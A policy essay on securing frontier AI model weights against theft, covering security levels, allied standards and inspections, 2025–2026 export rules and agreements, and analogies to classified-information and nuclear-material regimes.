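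A security standard can also be much narrower than a licence to release a model. Regulators could check that two people must approve any copy of the weights without having a say in what the company trains or sells. A mandatory SL3 standard with outside audits is therefore fairly easy to defend now. So is mandatory SL4 once a model can substantially automate AI research, which is roughly when Anthropic recommends it for the industry. Governments would need to help companies before requiring SL5, since companies can't meet that standard alone.

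As a first step, a federal rule could require developers to tell the government within 72 hours whenever they have good reason to think someone has copied their weights, even if no one has been harmed. The rule would cost almost nothing until a theft happened, wouldn't depend on any particular technology, and would give officials no control over research. It would also give the government a chance to warn other developers before the thief used the same method again.

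## The case for common standards among allied governments

The United States can regulate how an American developer guards its weights, but some of the machines that hold them may be in other countries. A developer with customers in Europe or Asia has good reasons to run copies of its model there. Answers arrive sooner, electricity may be cheaper, and some customers want their data to stay in their own country. The technicians and guards at those sites work under the host country's employment law, and that country's courts and intelligence services have power over the building.

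### One model at three sites

Suppose a developer runs the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples at three sites. The first is its own well-guarded building, where a capable spy agency would have a 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a year. The second is a rented hall in an allied country, where the chance is 5 per cent. The third is a new site elsewhere whose operator is still hiring security staff, and the chance is 20 per cent. These figures are invented. The table gives the yearly risk of theft if the agency attacks only the weakest site, and if it attacks all three and the attempts are independent.

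| Change | Agency attacks only the weakest site | Agency attacks every site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Halve the risk at the best site | 20 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Bring the weakest site up to the level of the second | 5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Remove the copy from the weakest site | 5 per cent | 7 per cent |

Spending on security achieves far more at the weakest site than at the best one. Improving the best site achieves almost nothing, and it might well cost the most because that site has already made the cheap improvements.

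The developer could make either of the last two changes without government help, by writing security terms into its contracts or refusing to use the third site. But it bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it may do neither. It also can't check a foreign technician against police and intelligence files, and a contract with a data centre doesn't bind the host country's spies. If several developers have similar models, the weakest site may belong to one of the others anyway.

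An ally that secures its copy of a model's weights may gain little if another ally leaves its own copy poorly protected. Suppose two allies each host a copy. Bringing a site up to standard costs its host $1 billion, and a theft from either site would cost each ally $20 billion. The chance of theft is 5 per cent if both sites meet the standard and 20 per cent if either falls short, because the thief goes to the weaker one. If both allies pay, each has an expected cost of $2 billion ($1 billion for security plus 5 per cent of $20 billion). If neither pays, each has an expected cost of $4 billion. An ally that pays alone has an expected cost of $5 billion, because its spending does not reduce the chance of theft while the other site remains below standard.

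With these numbers, each ally wants to pay as long as it is confident that the other will, and an agreement is useful mainly for providing that confidence. Cooperation is harder if strict rules drive business away. If an ally with lax rules attracts data centres worth $2.5 billion to it, its expected cost when the other ally pays is $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion it would face by cooperating. A promise is then no longer enough, so the agreement needs inspections and some penalty for hosts that fall short. This second case is probably closer to reality, because many governments badly want data centres.

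### What a shared standard would need

Allies would first need a common scale. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels, OpenAI and Anthropic have their own thresholds, and the European code lets each signatory choose which attackers it intends to stop. Governments also work from different catalogues of security controls. New Zealand has its own Information Security Manual, while the SL5 Standard builds on an American catalogue. A common scale would have to rate each site separately, since one company's sites can differ as much as the three in the example.

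The allies would also have to accept each other's vetting of staff. Otherwise, an engineer whom Britain has already investigated might wait months for a second investigation before repairing a server in Canada. The allies would need to agree on the minimum checks and on how quickly each country must tell the others that it has withdrawn someone's clearance, since a person who has lost access in London could still have it in Toronto until Canada is told.

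Somebody then has to inspect the buildings. An inspector could compare the list of people with access against the entry logs, try to start an unapproved program and open a few servers to look for devices under the memory modules. Inspectors from the host country know the local law and language but may be reluctant to fail a site that their government worked hard to attract, so joint teams would help. Inspections would do little to stop the host's own intelligence service, which could order a technician to cooperate and keep quiet. Governments could promise not to do this to each other, but it would be very hard to check that they had all kept the promise.

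Quick reporting matters because an attacker can use the same method at other sites. If a thief gets into one site through an unknown flaw, the others need to hear about it within days. California's 15-day deadline would be too slow, and neither California nor New York requires a report of a stolen model until somebody is hurt. Companies may also stay silent for fear of prosecution. QOSHE's *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a repost of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, recommends copying Singapore and Australia, which separate the officials who help hacking victims from those who enforce the law, so companies there can ask for help with less risk of a penalty.

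Finally, the allies would need rules for sending weights abroad. These could set the minimum security level a site must reach for each class of model, require the developer to keep the decryption keys in its home country, and require it to delete the copy when the hosting contract ends. Keeping the keys at home gives the developer some protection if a friendly host government falls. The developer could refuse to release the keys again, and the encrypted file at the site would become useless once the machines restarted. Until then, the copy in the chips' memory would remain exposed.

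### What allied governments have agreed so far

Since 2023, six official texts have dealt with AI security among allies or instructed officials to work on it. Only the oldest, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, discusses the theft of weights. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart CISA published it in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan and Singapore. The guidelines warn that an attacker who acquires a model's weights may be able to reproduce what the model does. They advise developers to control access to models and to record cryptographic fingerprints of the files, which would reveal tampering. The advice is voluntary. It is also general, because it covers AI systems of every kind, and it doesn't specify how capable an attacker a developer should be able to stop.

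Another text came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the heads of its cyber security agencies warned business leaders that frontier models would transform hacking within months. They urged leaders to isolate systems that don't need outside connections, fix flaws faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. These steps would make an AI developer's weights harder to steal. But the agencies were addressing every organisation with a computer network, and their warning was about AI as a tool for attacking those organisations. They also described their recommendations as nothing new.

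Security ministers from the same five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), commits them to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny and compared lessons from national exercises. A shared standard would need a list of such characteristics to decide which models require the strongest protection, but the communiqué doesn't include one. It also doesn't discuss how to guard a model, although its section on hostile states mentions that they exploit supply chains and vendors.

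Britain and Canada went furthest towards a common standard. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the partnership they renewed on 13 October commits them to work together on interoperable standards, so that each can recognise suitable security practices, and to identify priorities for common international standards. They will also send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels and explore staff exchanges. This covers parts of at least two of the five requirements, the common scale and information sharing. The announcement sets no deadline. It also doesn't mention weights, so the two governments could fulfil it with standards for testing models alone. Their influence over weight security is limited too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies.

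The Paris Call of 9 November has the widest membership of the 2026 texts. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as its first signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the US government did not.

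The signatories promise common technical standards for evaluating models, compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and faster sharing of information about serious cyber incidents. A stolen model could count as such an incident, though the text never mentions theft. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes stolen copies. The French and Dutch versions call for immediate results in "verification", a word missing from the Canadian version. The addition is welcome because any agreement on weight security would depend on verification, but the text doesn't explain who would verify what. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth.

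The American contribution is one sentence in NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also offers help to companies. In it, the White House orders the intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for engaging allies and sharing the findings. This binds American officials, but it concerns what rivals are building and, unlike many of the memorandum's other orders, has no deadline. Another passage gave several agencies 120 days to draw up baseline security practices for AI in the government's own national security systems. Allies could use that baseline as a starting point if the agencies publish it, though officials wrote it for government users rather than the companies that make the models.

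| Text | Who agreed to it | Protecting weights | Legal force | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI guidelines, November 2023 | Agencies from 18 countries | Mentioned briefly | None | None |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | The US president alone | Not mentioned in the passage on allies | Binds US agencies | None for allies |
| Five Eyes call to action, June 2026 | Heads of six agencies | Not mentioned | None | None |
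| Five Country communiqué, August 2026 | Ministers of five countries | Not mentioned | None | None |
| UK–Canada partnership, October 2026 | Two governments | Not mentioned | None stated | None yet, but common standards planned |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments by 10 November, plus companies | Not mentioned | No penalties | None |

### The export rule of January 2025

The United States once wrote something close to an international standard for hosting weights, and did so without a treaty. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025).

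The rule added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the list of controlled technology. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered the parameters of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, the threshold California later chose, and applied to all destinations. Operations used for fine-tuning counted towards the total. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the control excluded models whose weights anyone can download.

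The rule's provisions on data centres most resembled a security standard. A company could apply once for approved status and then import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, it needed a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security required it to have no ties to certain foreign military users. The security company Coalfire notes that approved data centres had to follow NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 Standard also builds on, at a baseline set by FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Companies from close partner countries could get a worldwide version of this status, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that they could place no more than 25 per cent of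 their AI computing power outside a favoured area.

This was a sensible way to raise security at the weakest sites. Almost every country that wants an AI industry needs American-designed chips, so operators had a commercial reason to meet the conditions and keep meeting them. A smaller programme from 2024 had used the same idea. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes it as approving overseas data centres in advance if they met strict physical and cyber security requirements. The 2025 conditions would have given new sites in countries with no rules of their own a definite minimum, but they would not have stopped a leading state, given that the SL5 Standard adds 43 further controls to the same catalogue.

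The rule's great weakness was political. The United States wrote it alone and sorted other countries by how far it trusted them, which was bound to displease those outside the top group. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry for weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026.

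### Data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere

The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a data centre anywhere in the world to get a licence for advanced American chips if it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.

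Whether chips need a separate licence depends on where they are going. Morrison Foerster lists three groups of countries for which the rule restores an earlier licence requirement. One group, D:4, includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so an American company that builds in the Gulf needs a licence for the chips. Officials can attach security conditions, but they decide case by case and don't publish the licences, so allies and customers can't tell how well a site in Abu Dhabi must protect the models it runs.

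The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption is reasonable if the worry is smuggled chips, because an American cloud company is unlikely to resell its own. It is much less reassuring for weights, because American companies are the most likely to host an American frontier model, and without a licence application, officials lose their usual opportunity to ask about guards and technicians.

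A data centre could comply fully with the November rule by turning away Chinese customers and still leave its servers open to a bribed engineer. The rule may help indirectly by making it harder for a Chinese company to rent overseas chips to run a stolen model. This help is limited by the rule's threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. That is equivalent to roughly 760 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, which rate about 15,800 units each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy of the two-terabyte model takes at least 25 of them. A renter could therefore run up to 30 copies while staying below the threshold, which would be plenty for a hacking unit, though too few to serve a country.

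### Lessons from classified information and nuclear material

Allies have shared secrets under formal agreements for decades, and those agreements contain most of what a weight-security standard would need. A typical agreement includes a table of equivalent markings, because national scales differ (Britain's lowest marking is Official, while America's is Confidential). The recipient promises to protect the material about as well as its own secrets of the same grade, to show it only to people with a clearance and a need to see it, and not to pass it to a third country without the sender's consent. Each side accepts the other's clearances, lets the other's security officials visit, and reports any loss.

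Allies could adapt their agreements on sharing classified information quite directly. The table of classification markings would become a table of security levels, and the rule on third countries would stop a host from moving a copy of the weights to a cheaper site over the border. The comparison is weaker for how the material is used. A government can lock a classified document in a safe and let a few dozen officials read it, whereas a commercial model has to run all day and respond to strangers. The weights also belong to a company, so the rules would slow down a business whose competitors may not be bound by them, rather than only the governments' own officials. Classified information has also leaked repeatedly under these agreements, often through people with valid clearances, so adopting similar rules would not by itself stop a well-placed insider.

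The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, agreed in 1979, originally covered material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended it to material in domestic use and storage. The convention sorts material into categories by type and quantity and sets protective measures for each. Two kilograms of plutonium, for instance, falls in the highest category, which requires a protected area, guards who can quickly reach response forces, and access only for people whose trustworthiness the state has checked. Members must make theft a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help each other recover stolen material.

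The nuclear security convention is the better model in one respect, because it is binding and sets a minimum level of protection according to the danger. The essay *America's Endangered AI* makes a similar comparison in calling for a single binding set of controls on how American developers store weights and who can access them, much as governments regulate nuclear security. The convention also shows that countries can agree on minimum protection without giving up control, since each member remains responsible for its own sites. But keeping that control leaves checking weak. International experts review a country's physical security only when it invites them, and the better-known nuclear inspections are meant to account for the material.

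The comparison fails partly because weights can be copied. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap that an inventory can reveal, and the police can sometimes recover it. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can recover every copy, so the convention's duties to search for and return material have no real equivalent. Plutonium also stays dangerous for decades, while a model that needs the strictest protection one year may be no more capable than freely available models two years later. A treaty that fixed its categories by training compute would soon protect the wrong models. Allies would need a technical body that could revise the categories every few months, and governments are usually reluctant to give such a body binding powers.

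### Sovereignty, access and secrecy

Inspection requires a government to let foreign officials into buildings that may also hold its citizens' medical or tax records. The government may also have to accept another country's judgement of who is fit to work there. The classified-information agreements show that allies can accept such terms, although the agreements cover material that a government has chosen to receive. For ordinary commercial data centres, it might be enough for the host country's inspectors to do most of the work and for allied officials to join a few visits chosen at random.

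Some allied governments would rather have their own models. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) endorsed a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and institutes in Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Sweden for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, partly to preserve their sovereignty. Pooling would reduce their dependence on American companies, but they would still need a common standard because a shared project would probably end up with staff and copies of the weights in several countries.

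The more serious grievance is American control over access. The licence order of June 2026 treated citizens of every foreign country alike, so Britons and Australians lost access to two Anthropic models along with everyone else. The Five Eyes call to action appeared ten days later, and GKToday's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Cybersecurity Risks* also notes this sequence. Allied agencies have come to rely on such models. New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC NZ, says in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* that it uses frontier models to understand the risks and advise the country's organisations. The November chip rule also contains a warning that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse position in the export-control system.

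An ally could fairly ask why it should spend billions guarding a model that the US government can switch off overnight. The obvious bargain is to offer access in return for security. A country whose sites meet the standard would get the same models as American customers, and the United States would promise to give written reasons and some notice before withdrawing them. No American government is likely to give up its emergency powers entirely, but even 30 days' notice would let a hospital or a bank arrange a replacement. The five ministers' interest in "timely access" suggests that allies would value the offer.

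Sharing details of the defences creates its own risk, because a list of weaknesses is useful to a thief and easy to leak. Suppose that five governments each let 20 officials read the full inspection reports, and that each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of passing them to a hostile state in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent a year. The allies don't need to share that much. Inspectors could keep the full report at the site and send the other governments only the site's security level and the date of the visit. Urgent flaws that affect several sites do need to be shared, since the other sites can't fix them without knowing about them. The secure channels that Britain and Canada plan to use seem suitable for this, with a short list of recipients.

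A standard for allies also excludes other countries, including some where developers want to build. If Singapore or Saudi Arabia can never qualify, it has little reason to improve its sites, and its companies may turn to Chinese open-weight models. It seems better to let any country's site apply and to judge it on what inspectors find. That works well enough at the level meant to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, but badly for the most sensitive models, because a government can still order the staff of a site that passed every test to give it access. Allies would have to reserve those models for countries they trust, and admit that a checklist can't replace political judgement about which countries those are.

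### Whether China could take part

China does sign broad statements on AI. In February 2025 it was among 58 countries that endorsed a declaration on open and ethical AI at a Paris summit (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). The United States and Britain did not endorse it. British officials thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and failed to address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. In July 2026 China also chaired a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in Chengdu. Their joint statement focused on connectivity, economic growth and digital skills (APEC, 2026). Countries agreed easily on these subjects partly because none of them had to give up an advantage.

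There is some support in China for firmer commitments. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an enforceable agreement on unacceptable uses and behaviour of AI by the end of 2026. Its individual signatories include Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, one of the companies that American agencies accuse of systematic distillation. His signature doesn't commit the Chinese state, and with less than a month left, governments look unlikely to meet the deadline.

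A full security standard shared with China would make little sense for the allies. Most of the strongest defences are meant to stop China, and joint inspections would show its agencies how those defences work. China would presumably object to American inspectors in its own data centres for the same reason. A mutual promise not to steal weights would not be worth much either, since states routinely deny spying and copying a file leaves the original in place.

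A narrower agreement is more plausible. China, Russia and the United States all belong to the nuclear convention because none of them wants terrorists to get plutonium. They have a similar interest in keeping models that can help design a pathogen away from criminals and extremist groups. Each country could agree to hold its own developers to roughly SL3 for such models, make the theft of weights a crime, and warn the others if a dangerous model was stolen or leaked. No country would have to disclose how its sites defend against attacks by states.

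Open weights would be the hardest part of the agreement. Requiring developers to guard a dangerous model against criminals is pointless if they may publish its weights the next day, so the agreement would have to forbid publication above some level of danger. Chinese companies have built much of their international following on free downloads, and American companies publish models too. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on a test for when a model is too dangerous to release, which even allied governments have not managed to do.
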